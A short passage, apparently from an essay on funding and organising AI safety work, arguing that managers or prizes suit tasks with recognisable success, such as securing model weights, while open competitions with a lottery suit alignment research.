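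The best choice therefore depends mainly on whether people can recognise success. When they can, as with securing model weights or verifying a firewall, a manager or a prize can speed up the work at fairly low risk. Success is seldom that easy to recognise in alignment research, where an open competition, with a lottery among the middle-ranked entries, is less likely to let one person's mistake misdirect all the work.
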